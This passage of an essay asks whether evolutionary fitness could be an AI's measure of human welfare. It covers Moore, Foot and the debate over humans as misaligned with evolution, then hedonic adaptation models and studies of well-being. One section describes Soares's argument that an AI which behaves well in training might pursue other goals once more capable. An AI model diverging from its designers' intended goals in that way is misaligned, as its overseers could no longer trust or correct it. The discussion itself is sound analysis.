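The fitness view also gives a strange account of what Cline did to his patients. A woman who came for a baby and had one passed on half her genes to it, whoever the father was. Unless Cline's genes were worse for the child's health than another donor's, her fitness was as high as it would have been with that donor. The fitness view therefore implies that Cline did her no harm, and that the victims were the men whose sperm he didn't use. Several mothers evidently disagreed, since they joined their children in campaigning to make such deception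 a crime, and Indiana did so.

Nobody outside Cline's life can say how happy it has been, so a comparison with theories of welfare needs some invented details. Imagine three people:

- A doctor secretly has 94 children by his patients. He is content for decades, until the truth comes out in his seventies and ruins his good name.
- A sperm donor has 30 children he will never meet. He does it for the money, finds his job dull, has two good friends and has given up on becoming a musician.
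- A translator never wanted children and has no close relatives. She loves her work, and she and her friends have eaten together every Sunday for thirty years.

| Rank (1 = highest) | Fitness | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Donor | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Translator | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A desire theorist would have to decide whether the doctor minded losing his reputation more than the donor minded giving up music. An objective list theorist would rank the doctor last if the list includes honest relationships, but perhaps not if professional achievement counts heavily.

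The translator comes first on all three theories only because her life is so pleasant. If she were lonely and bored, she might come last on all of them, but her fitness would be the same. An AI that measured her welfare by her fitness would rate the two lives as equally good for her.

### "More evolved" and "better"

Someone might reply that these are only intuitions and that science should overrule them. G. E. Moore discusses whether science can do that when he criticizes Herbert Spencer in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903).

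Moore points out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive, which may not be the fittest for any good purpose. If the earth slowly cooled, a species we consider far lower than ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain its success as well as it explains ours. Moore also mentions the popular belief that "higher" races had tended to outlast "lower" ones, such as Native Americans, and he explains that success by saying that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

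Spencer argued that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as societies become less warlike and more cooperative. Moore replies that Spencer tried to show only that peaceful conduct is more evolved, and seemed not to notice that he also needed to show that more evolved conduct is better. Moore uses the term "naturalistic fallacy" for equating goodness with a natural property, such as being more evolved or being pleasant.

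Elsewhere, as Moore acknowledges, Spencer wrote as a hedonist. But for a hedonist, pleasure makes conduct better, and the most life may not bring the most pleasure. Suppose one person lives for 50 years with 4 units of pleasure a year, and another for 100 years with 1 unit a year. A hedonist should prefer the shorter life, which contains 200 units instead of 100. Spencer seems committed to preferring the longer one, because he held that more life is better as long as it contains a surplus of pleasure. If so, he didn't really think pleasure was the only good.

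Moore allows that someone could connect evolution with value without committing a fallacy. Evolution might have produced steadily better things, or being more evolved might be a reliable sign of being better. But we could only find this out by first deciding what is better and then checking whether evolution matches it. Once we had done that, Moore thinks, we would hardly need evolution as a guide. AI designers who turn to biology to avoid taking sides in philosophy face the same difficulty, because they need some idea of what welfare is before they can check that fitness is a good measure of it.

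Someone who equates fitness with welfare can accept that the two words differ in meaning and still argue that they refer to the same thing. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning. An educated person in 1700 knew what water was and could sensibly have wondered whether it was a compound, yet chemists later discovered that water is H₂O. We can therefore have two concepts of a single property without realising it. Moore's argument is vulnerable to this reply because he either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or thought that whatever is true of one is true of the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moore's Moral Philosophy*.

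This reply shows that the identity is possible, but chemists had evidence that water is H2O. They started with samples that everyone agreed were water and found the same compound in all of them. For welfare, the samples would be lives that nearly everyone agrees are going well or badly, and fitness doesn't match those judgments. The defender could insist that the translator's happy life only looks good, as fool's gold only looks like gold. People accept that fool's gold isn't gold because they were already using the word "gold" for a particular metal. The translator has no similar reason to change her mind, since she already knows that she has no descendants and doesn't think this makes her life bad.

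The fact that water is H₂O explains how it behaves. The water in a kettle boils at 100°C because of the forces between the molecules in that kettle. Evolution also explains a lot about welfare, such as why burns hurt and why company is pleasant, but through the fitness of our ancestors. A person's own fitness explains almost nothing about how their life feels to them. For example, a burn hurts a sterile man as much as it hurts a father of ten.

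### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, thought Moore was wrong to separate goodness so sharply from nature. When we say that an oak with weak roots has bad roots, we are stating a fact about how oaks live, not expressing our tastes. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that we evaluate human beings in the same basic way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* entry sets out the argument that you can't understand something as a living thing without some idea of how its kind lives, which also tells you what it needs and what would be a defect in it. For example, to see that an animal is eating, and not just taking in material that happens to keep it alive, you need some idea of what normally nourishes animals of its kind. An unusual trait isn't necessarily a defect. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head can still do everything a blue tit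 needs to do.

Foot denied that human good consists in fitness, even though plants and animals live by surviving and reproducing. Humans can reason about what is worth doing, so their good includes acting well on reasons. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them needn't be, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". A person's work may be a good reason to give up family life. When having children is good for people, she thought, this has to do with things like the parents' love and ambition for them, which the number of descendants doesn't measure.

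In an earlier essay on euthanasia, Foot listed some basic human goods, including not having to work far beyond one's capacity, having the support of a family or community, more or less satisfying one's hunger, having hopes for the future and being able to lie down to rest at night. The translator could have all of these. Foot also thought that merely staying alive without suffering is not a good in itself, so she didn't equate welfare with survival either.

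Not all of Foot's later theory is a theory of welfare, because what makes someone a good human being can be very bad for them. One of her examples is a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. She thought his choice was rational and good, but she didn't think she had to show that it was in his interest.

Some critics think Foot's account no longer fits biology. She treats each kind of organism as having a fairly stable way of life that sets standards for its members, while biologists often explain organisms through genes and populations that change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* notes that evolutionary biology makes it harder to ground ethics in natural purposes. If a trait's purpose is whatever selection favoured it for, that purpose may have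 little to do with what is good for the animal.

In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi defends the neo-Aristotelians with an "organizational" account of function, on which a part's function is, roughly, what it does to maintain the organism that in turn maintains the part. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. This account makes the individual organism central again. It also ties function less closely to fitness, because having offspring usually does little to maintain the parent and may wear the parent out.

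Bloomfield, by contrast, tries to rebuild Foot's ethics on evolutionary fitness. He thinks she rejected evolutionary biology because she believed that it gives anyone without children a fitness of zero. On the propensity account, that belief is mistaken. A strong, fertile oak in perfect soil has a fitness above zero even if it is too far from other oaks to reproduce, and so does a healthy monk or nun.

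He then defines flourishing in terms of "life problems", which all members of a species face. An organism flourishes if it has developed, to an excellent degree, the propensities that solve those problems in normal circumstances. Humans have to regulate their appetites and emotions, deal with danger, get on with others, and make plans and carry them out. The traits that solve these problems are temperance, courage, justice and wisdom, so on his account people flourish by becoming virtuous.

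Bloomfield's account is probably the best case for linking fitness to the human good, but it doesn't make them identical. He says that sterile worker bees and sterile people have a fitness of zero and can still flourish. Fitness helps explain why certain traits matter, but flourishing depends on having those traits.

Flourishing in Bloomfield's sense is also probably not the same as welfare. If a dictator locked a wise, brave, fair and temperate woman in a cold cell for thirty years, she would still meet the definition, because she would have all the propensities that solve life's problems in normal circumstances. Some ancient Stoics would have agreed that her life was going well, but most people would want an AI to get her out.

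Bloomfield argues that we should expect virtue, parenting and welfare to go together, because if the traits that make someone a good parent were very different from those that make that person's own life go well, the species would be heading for extinction. But selection only requires parents to raise their young, not to benefit from it. Nor does every parent have to do this work, since other people raised Cline's 94 children.

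### Do people want fitness?

A desire theorist could also defend the fitness view by arguing that if people wanted fitness above everything else, getting it would be good for them, regardless of Moore's or Foot's arguments.

People's behaviour suggests that they don't pursue fitness itself. They are what Tooby and Cosmides call "adaptation executers", acting on desires that raised fitness in the past, whether or not they still do. Sotala lists some of the desires involved in having children, including the desires to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, even other people's. In ancestral conditions, these desires together led to descendants. None of them is a desire for descendants as such, and someone can fully satisfy the desire to look after children by adopting.

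The AI researcher Nate Soares suggests a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that guides you more efficiently to safe places with plenty of food. They would also adjust your attractiveness to make up for any mates you lost by no longer caring about art. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once, but most people would be horrified. Similarly, most parents wouldn't stop loving a child who no longer had any genes.

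In surveys in wealthy countries, people typically say they want about two children, and many end up with fewer. So low birth rates don't show that people have stopped wanting children. Some people miss out on children they wanted, and an AI that cared about them might help with money, housing or fertility treatment. But people who want only two children don't want as many descendants as possible.

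Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala takes the other 78% to have or want children, though some of them may have been undecided. Either way, the desire for children is common but not universal. A desire theory therefore doesn't support an AI nudging the 22% towards parenthood.

Sotala argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, which counts against the objection that modern life has distorted what people want. Sotala quotes anthropological evidence that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study, or 38%, ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Parents on the move could not carry several small children at once, and food was often scarce.

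This evidence shows that foragers did not want as many births as possible, but not that they acted against their fitness, because a mother who tries to raise three infants at once may lose all of them. Modern behaviour is better evidence that people act against their fitness. Rich couples could raise many more children than they do, and welfare programmes would support the children of many poorer couples. Lack of information doesn't explain this, since evolutionary biologists know more about fitness than anyone, and there are no reports of them donating sperm in large numbers.

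### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as a precedent for misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what its designers intended. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Soares argues that selection optimised apes for inclusive fitness, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. An AI that behaved well in training might likewise turn out to pursue something else once it became more capable.

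If Soares is right about humans, fitness is a bad welfare target because it was never what people cared about. The mismatch would get worse as an AI became more powerful. What people wanted and what raised their fitness overlapped fairly well when they often couldn't get one without the other. Better technology lets people have sex without having children, and it could let an AI pursuing fitness produce children without anything else that people value.

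Sotala thinks it is misleading to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In Sotala's example, a breeder who wants light-coloured moths lets more of the light ones breed, and the gene variant for lightness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the gene's copies in one generation. Each copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies on average, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those averages are the variants' fitnesses. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favoured it.

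No breeder directs natural selection, and the traits it favours keep changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became more common because birds found them harder to see. When the air cleared, light moths took over again. In Sotala's view, selection gave humans many separate desires, including desires for children, art and company, and people today mostly still act on them, though they weigh them differently. On this view, a childless painter is still acting on desires that evolution selected for.

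One commenter replied that the moths' colour didn't change at random, because each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to the real target than any colour does. This seems right. Sotala accepted the more modest version of Soares's argument, that a desire can persist after it stops having the effect for which it evolved, but objected to the idea that human behaviour has become completely detached from what selection favoured.

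Sotala's account supports the shared-values view of welfare over one based on fitness. If selection favoured many different things at different times, there is no single goal behind human desires for an AI to adopt as the "true" one, so it would have to look at the desires themselves. That still wouldn't settle which of them are good for people, since Sotala includes sexual jealousy among the things people evolved to feel.

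Cannell argues that human evolution was a great success for alignment. By his estimate, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. He adds that archaeologists have found no ruins of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce, though he concedes that we would be unlikely to find ourselves in a world where our own ancestors had done so. In his view, it doesn't matter that some individuals use condoms, because the species as a whole is thriving.

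Cannell's critics answered that selection mostly acts on a gene's share of the gene pool, not on its total number of copies, and that people plainly pass up chances to increase their genes' share. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups and on whole species. The critics are probably right about which kind of selection has the larger effect, but that question matters more for predicting AI behaviour than for defining welfare.

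Cannell's argument doesn't show that large numbers make people well off, and he doesn't claim it does. One commenter who agreed that humans are successful suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass. The commenter added that cattle do even better than we do by that measure, because we breed them for food.

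## Why do good and bad feelings fade, and how far?

People enjoy food, sex and company because these things helped their ancestors leave descendants. Selection favoured such feelings for their effect on what people did next. Hunger only has to get you to your next meal, and if the pleasure of that meal lasted for years, you'd have little reason to look for another. A person's happiness may therefore not be even a rough record of how well their life is going, either biologically or for them, so feelings may not connect fitness to welfare.

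Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings or life satisfaction toward an earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. It could be partial, or it could be complete, so that gaining a fortune or losing a leg makes no lasting difference. Researchers can use models to explain why feelings would fade, but they need studies of people to find out how far.

### A scale that moves

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2007), presents the best-known model, in which happiness is a tool for comparing actions. A forager looks over the landscape, decides where to gather fruit and comes home with a harvest, y, that depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. The harvest stands for all the everyday goals that used to favour reproduction, including health, sex and the well-being of friends and family. A harvest of y gives her happiness V(y), and she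 chooses the action with the highest expected happiness.

A brain can produce only so much reward, so her happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. She also can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. The argument needs both limits. If she could feel every difference, any scale on which more fruit meant more happiness would work. If happiness had no ceiling, selection could make the scale so steep that she never missed a difference.

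With both limits in place, the most useful scale puts all of its steepness where her choices matter. As the smallest difference she can feel shrinks towards zero, the best scale becomes a single step:

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V(y) = 0 if y < ŷ

where ŷ, the reference point, is the harvest to expect from the best action open to her.

Suppose one tree yields 52 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 48, and each tree's harvests vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If a forager's reference point is 52, the better tree gives her a 50% chance of being happy and the worse tree a 21% chance, which is a difference she can feel. If her reference point is still 30, left over from a drought, both trees would make her happy more than 99.9% of the time, and she couldn't feel which was better. She would then bring home less fruit than foragers whose reference points had moved up.

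In this example, a forager who always makes the best choice is happy half the time, whether her valley is rich or poor, because the reference point adjusts to what the valley yields. Once she is choosing well, only luck separates her good days from her bad ones. An observer could tell from her happiness whether today's harvest had beaten expectations, but not whether she was feasting or barely getting by.

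The all-or-nothing step is a simplification. If very high and very low moods have a physical cost, the best scale becomes a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest at the reference point, and a result that exactly matches expectations feels neutral. If good or bad fortune also tends to persist, last year's result is the best guide to this year's, so it becomes the reference point. For example, suppose a woman who has been earning $30,000 a year gets a raise:

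| Year | Income | Reference point | Difference | How it feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 | A gain |
| 2 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0 | Neutral |
| 3 | $38,000 | $40,000 | −$2,000 | A loss |

In year 3, she feels worse off although she earns $8,000 more than before the raise. Adaptation can also be slower. If her reference point were the average of the previous two years, year 2 would still feel like a gain of $5,000.

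Other people's results come into it because they help to separate skill from luck. If good rain has filled everyone's baskets, a full basket says little about whether the forager chose well. When Rayo and Becker combine this with adaptation over time, her happiness depends on how much her harvest has changed compared with the average change among her neighbours:

(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)

where ȳ is the neighbours' average and t is the current year. If everyone's income rises by $10,000, nobody feels a gain. If only the neighbours' incomes rise, she feels worse, but only until she gets used to it. A neighbour who has always been rich bothers her less than one who has just become rich.

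Burnham and Phelan trace people's habit of comparing themselves with others to competition for relative reproductive success. In Rayo and Becker's model, by contrast, selection rewards only the size of a forager's own harvest, yet she still compares herself with others. So envy could have evolved even where nobody gained by outdoing a neighbour.

The model has the awkward implication that a forager who understood how her feelings worked might take it easy this year to lower her expectations and enjoy next year more. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not notice that they adapt, and cite psychologists who found that people underestimate how much they will get used to things. If so, people keep chasing raises partly because they overestimate how long the pleasure will last.

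Rayo and Becker work out the best design of feelings for an ancestral environment, but not how selection might have reached it. They also set out to explain why people get used to things and compare themselves with others, so it isn't surprising that their model produces both. The model is more useful for showing that a well-designed feeling needn't reflect how much someone has. It doesn't predict which changes people will get used to, and Rayo and Becker leave that question to others.

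### Agents that are hard to please

Rayo and Becker's forager already knows what to expect from every tree. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) studied simulated agents that had to learn what to expect. Each agent moved around a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison, traps and one square of food. It scored a point for every step it spent on the food square and lost a point for every step on poison.

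The agents learned by a standard method called Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each square and adjusts it after every reward. Following an existing approach to designing rewards, the researchers let the reward differ from the score. An agent learned from

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

where r is the points it has just scored, Q is what it expected from that action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers chose. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much the agent's reward depends on the points themselves, on expectations and on comparison with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues searched through many settings and compared the best agent of each kind. The table gives average lifetime scores.

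| What the agent's reward depended on | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectations only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectations and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. An agent rewarded only with points gets zero on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has already tried, and it wanders until it happens to find the food. For an agent with an aspiration level of 0.9, every empty square falls short, so it lowers its estimate of the squares it has visited and moves on to those it hasn't.

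Expectations helped more when the food moved. In a simplified world of four squares, the agent that cared only about points came to value the food square at up to 100. When the food moved elsewhere, the agent stayed on the empty square for a long time while that estimate slowly fell. The comparing agent's estimate had levelled off at about 5, and that of the agent with both features at about 1, so they left the empty square much sooner.

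Dubey and colleagues define an agent's "happiness" as its reward at each moment, which they acknowledge is very simple. In a version where agents had to find their way back to the food after every visit, the agent with expectations had only a few bursts of happiness when it first found the food, then stayed at a steady level for the rest of its life. The comparing agent was unhappy early on and became happier once it learned where to go.

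In the simplest grid, the best comparing agent found far more food than the agent that cared only about points, but its life was unhappy on balance. It had a comparison weight of 0.4 and an aspiration level of 0.9, so a step on the food square gave it 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04 units of happiness and a step on an empty square gave it −0.36. Its lifetime happiness was 0.4 × (2,097 − 0.9 × 2,500), or about −61, while the other agent's was about +397. Changing the arbitrary weights would change the sizes of these totals but not their signs.

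An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, by contrast, gets a small reward for standing on an empty square, so it will most likely never find the food. But more dissatisfaction isn't always better. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, a comparing agent came to dislike the starting squares so much that it avoided the food, taking three steps to reach it from the next square instead of one. When Dubey and colleagues offered agents several nearly identical options, comparison left the agents permanently dissatisfied without improving their scores.

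These simulations show that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner. They don't show that human discontent evolved for this reason, because engineers can make agents explore in other ways, such as by adding a bonus for novelty, and evolution might have found those too. It is also unclear whether a negative number in a grid resembles feeling bad. But the reward settings that produced the highest scores also produced agents that were often unhappy, so a designer can't assume that an agent that performs well is happy.

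### Why most alarms are false

Some bad feelings don't match a person's circumstances even at the start. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with his smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire. Nesse thinks selection made fear, vomiting and other defences prone to false alarms for a similar reason.

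His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by scientists and other thinkers, gives the rule for a defence that is either on or off. It is worth using whenever

cost of the defence < expected harm without it − expected harm with it

Suppose running away uses 200 units of energy, an injury is as harmful as losing 20,000 units, and running always prevents the injury. If p is the probability that a rustle in the grass is a predator, running is worthwhile when 200 < p × 20,000, or when p is more than 1 in 100. If running prevented only half of the injuries, the threshold would be 1 in 50.

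Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a predator. It uses 20,000 units if it always runs, but if it never runs it is injured twice on average and loses 40,000. Always running is therefore better, even though about 98 of the 100 flights are unnecessary. An animal that ran only when a predator was more likely than not would ignore all 100 rustles and do as badly as one that never ran.

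Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he couldn't at first believe his calculations. They imply that when a defence reduces fitness only slightly, false alarms will vastly outnumber responses to real danger, and that this is "normal and optimal, albeit terribly distressing".

The calculation barely includes distress. It includes the time and energy used in running away and the meals missed, because those affect reproduction, but it includes 98 moments of terror only if they affect reproduction too. Someone who has a panic attack in a supermarket may have an alarm system that is working as selection shaped it to, and the attack is still awful for them.

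Nesse also uses the principle to argue that doctors can often relieve suffering by blocking defences that aren't needed, as long as they can anticipate when the patient will need them. A panic attack may still be abnormal, since an alarm can be too sensitive even by Nesse's rule. But even a perfectly set alarm would frighten people much more often than they are in danger.

### Lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents

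The most famous evidence that people adapt to almost anything is a small American study from 1978 by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They asked 22 lottery winners, a comparison group of 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from ordinary things such as talking to a friend or eating breakfast.

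Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports that the accident victims in the study scored 0.86 points below the comparison group on a five-point range, which is a large gap. They were still above the middle of the scale, so they were happier than many people would expect. An influential 1984 review nonetheless gave the impression that all three groups were about equally happy.

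The gap between the winners and the comparison group was only 0.18 points, but with 22 people in each group, chance could easily hide a real benefit or produce an apparent one. The researchers also interviewed people only once and had no reliable record of how happy they had been before. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) point out that outgoing people may be happier to begin with and more likely to do things that lead to spinal injuries. If so, the accident victims' happiness had fallen further than a comparison with their neighbours would show.

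Despite these problems, the idea of a "hedonic treadmill", in which people pursue happiness without becoming happier, dominated the field for decades. According to the handbook chapter *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, many researchers believed that genes mostly determine a person's level of well-being and that trying to raise it is futile. They began to change their minds in the 2000s, when they could follow the same people for years.

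### Following the same people for years

Clark and colleagues used 20 years of answers to a German survey that asks people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The more than 130,000 answers came from people aged 16 to 60. The researchers compared each person's ratings before and after an event with that person's ratings at other times. This removes the problem that people who were already unhappy may be more likely to lose their jobs.

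Men didn't get used to unemployment. In their first year without work, they rated their lives about one point lower than when they had a job, even after the researchers adjusted for household income and health. The gap was still about 1.1 points after four to five years out of work, and about 0.75 after five years or more. Women started with a smaller gap of about 0.55 points, which may have shrunk after several years, but few women in the sample were unemployed for that long.

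People recover when they find work. According to Replication Index, better-controlled studies haven't confirmed early reports that unemployment leaves people less happy long after they get a new job. A new job also doesn't make people happier than those who never lost one, as we would expect if they compared it with the bad years just before. The chapter attributes most of the effect of unemployment to dissatisfaction with income, which seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues' finding that the effect remains after adjusting for income. Both could be right, since people may be unhappy about their income partly because it no longer comes from a job.

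Other events looked very different in the German data. Life satisfaction peaked around the year of a wedding, and Clark and colleagues couldn't rule out that it then returned to its earlier level. The death of a husband or wife caused the largest drop, but life satisfaction had mostly recovered after two years. Divorced people recovered quickly, and the effect of a birth on parents also faded.

The result for marriage depends on which earlier period you compare it with. Many German couples live together for years before they marry, so their happiness the year before the wedding already includes most of the benefit of having a partner. Replication Index cites a 2006 study by Zimmermann and Easterlin, who found that single people became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier still around the wedding. Their happiness then fell back to the level they had reached while living together,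 which was still higher than when they were single.

The chapter's analysis of German data from 2008 to 2016 supports this. People who had a partner throughout averaged 7.27 on the 10-point scale, and people who had none averaged 6.70. Those who began single and found a partner scored about 7.3, like those who had one throughout. Those who had lost a partner some years earlier scored 6.71, like those who were single throughout. The pattern suggests that having a partner matters and that people don't get used to it, although those who found partners may have been more cheerful to begin with.

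Researchers disagree about whether people recover fully from widowhood. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a 2007 review by Clark's co-author Richard Lucas, lists the death of a spouse, divorce, unemployment and disability among events followed by lasting changes in well-being. Clark and colleagues found complete recovery from widowhood and divorce. But their sample included only 123 widowers and 377 widows, and they note that earlier studies of adaptation had reached somewhat different conclusions. It seems safer to say that most widowed people recover a good deal than that they all recover completely.

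The treadmill theory is most worrying when applied to disability, because a government that believed it might see little point in wheelchair ramps. Lucas followed people in German and British surveys and found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction after they became disabled, with little sign of recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used a different statistical method on one of those surveys and found considerable adaptation. Replication Index adds that many of the people Lucas studied were old and in declining health, so their circumstances were still getting worse and they had no stable condition to adapt to.

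In a 2014 study that the chapter describes, people who had limited mobility from birth were more satisfied with their lives than people who became disabled later. Satisfaction depended on when the disability began, not how long the person had had it. If time alone were enough to restore satisfaction, people who had lived with an injury for decades should have caught up. Schimmack argues that people born with a disability form their hopes around it, while people disabled later have to give up hopes they already had.

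*Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) helps explain some of the disagreement. It studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who developed difficulty with everyday activities such as dressing or washing. People whose difficulty was temporary returned, on average, to their earlier level of well-being, while those whose difficulty lasted saw their well-being fall sharply and recover much less. A study that mixed the two groups would therefore find "adaptation" among people whose difficulty had gone away. The size of the decline also depended on how well-being was measured. At the onset of disability, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while symptoms of depression worsened by 0.27.

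*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) looks more favourable to the treadmill. It covers misfortunes that people can't control, such as bereavement, serious illness and being the victim of a crime. In German data, these events no longer predicted lower life satisfaction over two-year intervals. In Australian data, they predicted a decline over one-year intervals, but oddly only among people who exercised a lot. Because the analysis combines many kinds of event, quick recovery from some could hide lasting harm from others.

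*Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) reports that people can adapt fully to some major shocks, but that unemployment and marriage can change their well-being for the long term, and that people differ in how far and how fast they adapt. This is a fair summary of the field. Rayo and Becker's model can accommodate partial adaptation, but it doesn't explain why a man would get used to being divorced but not to being unemployed. The surveys don't establish why either. Unemployment may keep causing new disappointments, such as bills and rejection letters, or bad feelings may fade more slowly when the person can still do something about their cause.

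### Better lotteries and better houses

Lotteries are useful to researchers because chance decides who wins. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, describes how Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini used this in a study published in 2020. They surveyed 3,334 people who had played in two Swedish lotteries. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000), about 18 times as many winners as Brickman had.

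More than a decade after winning, winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing. The gain showed no sign of fading. Most winners still had much of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They were much more content with their finances but no more content with their health, friends or family.

The researchers also asked people how happy they were. Large winners gave slightly higher answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Lindqvist suggests that people answer a question about happiness by thinking of how they feel at the moment, and a question about satisfaction by comparing what they have with what they think they can expect from life. If he is right, the result fits the models fairly well, because the models describe feelings, which may have faded. But money may still have had an effect on happiness that was too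 small for the study to detect.

According to Replication Index, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) tested adaptation with an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. They studied extremely poor families living in shacks made of cardboard and tin, some of whom were chosen at random to receive simple prefabricated houses. These families became much more satisfied with their housing, and stayed that way. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life in general, but that gain completely disappeared within about 28 months.

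The families' feelings may have faded as the houses became familiar. Their standards may have risen, so that they felt as good as before about life in general but now thought a decent life should include more. Or they may have stopped thinking about the house when asked about life as a whole. Schimmack favours the last explanation, because people who move house within Germany show the same pattern. They stay more satisfied with their homes, but their overall life satisfaction hardly changes.

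These explanations have different implications for welfare. If the families' feelings really returned to their old level, a hedonist has to say that the houses no longer make them happier, though living in them might still prevent illness that would make them miserable later. If the families just raised their standards, they may feel better every day than they would have in the shack, but their ratings don't show it. A survey that asks people for a single number can't distinguish between these possibilities.

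### What a faded feeling leaves out

If feelings reset, they are a poor record of fitness. In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager who brings home enough for six children and one who can barely feed herself are equally happy on average, as long as each is doing as well as her surroundings allow. Real people's feelings don't reset so completely, but the changes that have lasting effects on them don't correspond to reproductive success either. For example, a Swedish pensioner who wins the lottery can be more satisfied for a decade without having more descendants.

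The models explain why feelings don't track total success at surviving and reproducing. That doesn't give an AI reason to ignore feelings and look at fitness directly, because the total would matter for welfare only if welfare were fitness, which is the claim at issue.

Feelings are better evidence of welfare than of fitness, because on almost any theory of welfare it is bad for a person to be miserable. Pain and panic are bad for the person feeling them, whether or not they evolved as false alarms that do less harm than missing a real threat. If a widow's grief has really eased, her life has become better in that respect.

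But the level of happiness people return to doesn't show how good or bad a change was for them. Suppose a pianist loses two fingers, is wretched for a year, takes up teaching and is then as cheerful as ever. A hedonist would say that the only harm was the year of misery. A desire theorist would point out that she still wants to play and would take the fingers back if she could. On an objective list that includes achievement, she may have lost a great deal, or teaching may be just as good an achievement. All three views are consistent with her being cheerful again, so her recovery doesn't show which of them is right.

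After 28 months in the prefabricated houses, the families rated their quality of life no higher than if they had stayed in their shacks. But they were still much happier with their housing, and few would probably ask to go back to cardboard and tin. An AI that had only the overall rating would conclude that the houses had stopped doing them any good.

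## Do people who succeed in evolutionary terms report happier lives?

Raising children to adulthood is the main way people pass on their genes. If feelings track evolutionary fitness, parents should be happier than similar people without children, and few other achievements should feel as rewarding as raising a child. A close match between feelings and fitness would make fitness a reasonable proxy for welfare.

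### Parents and people without children

Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* that good feelings reward people for raising their fitness and bad feelings warn them of threats to it. They predicted that parents, who have more at stake than other people, would feel more of both, with the good outweighing the bad. The researchers expected parenthood to have an even clearer effect on people's sense of meaning, because a lasting sense of purpose would keep parents going through the years when the work isn't much fun.

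They tested this on survey answers from 5,556 people in ten countries, including China, Peru, Poland and the UK. The last column of the table adjusts for sex, age, country and relationship status.

| Measure | Parents | Nonparents | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (0–10) | 6.81 | 6.18 | 0.32 (−0.33 to 0.97) |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.20 | 0.03 (−0.37 to 0.42) |
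| Meaning in life (1–7) | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.22) |

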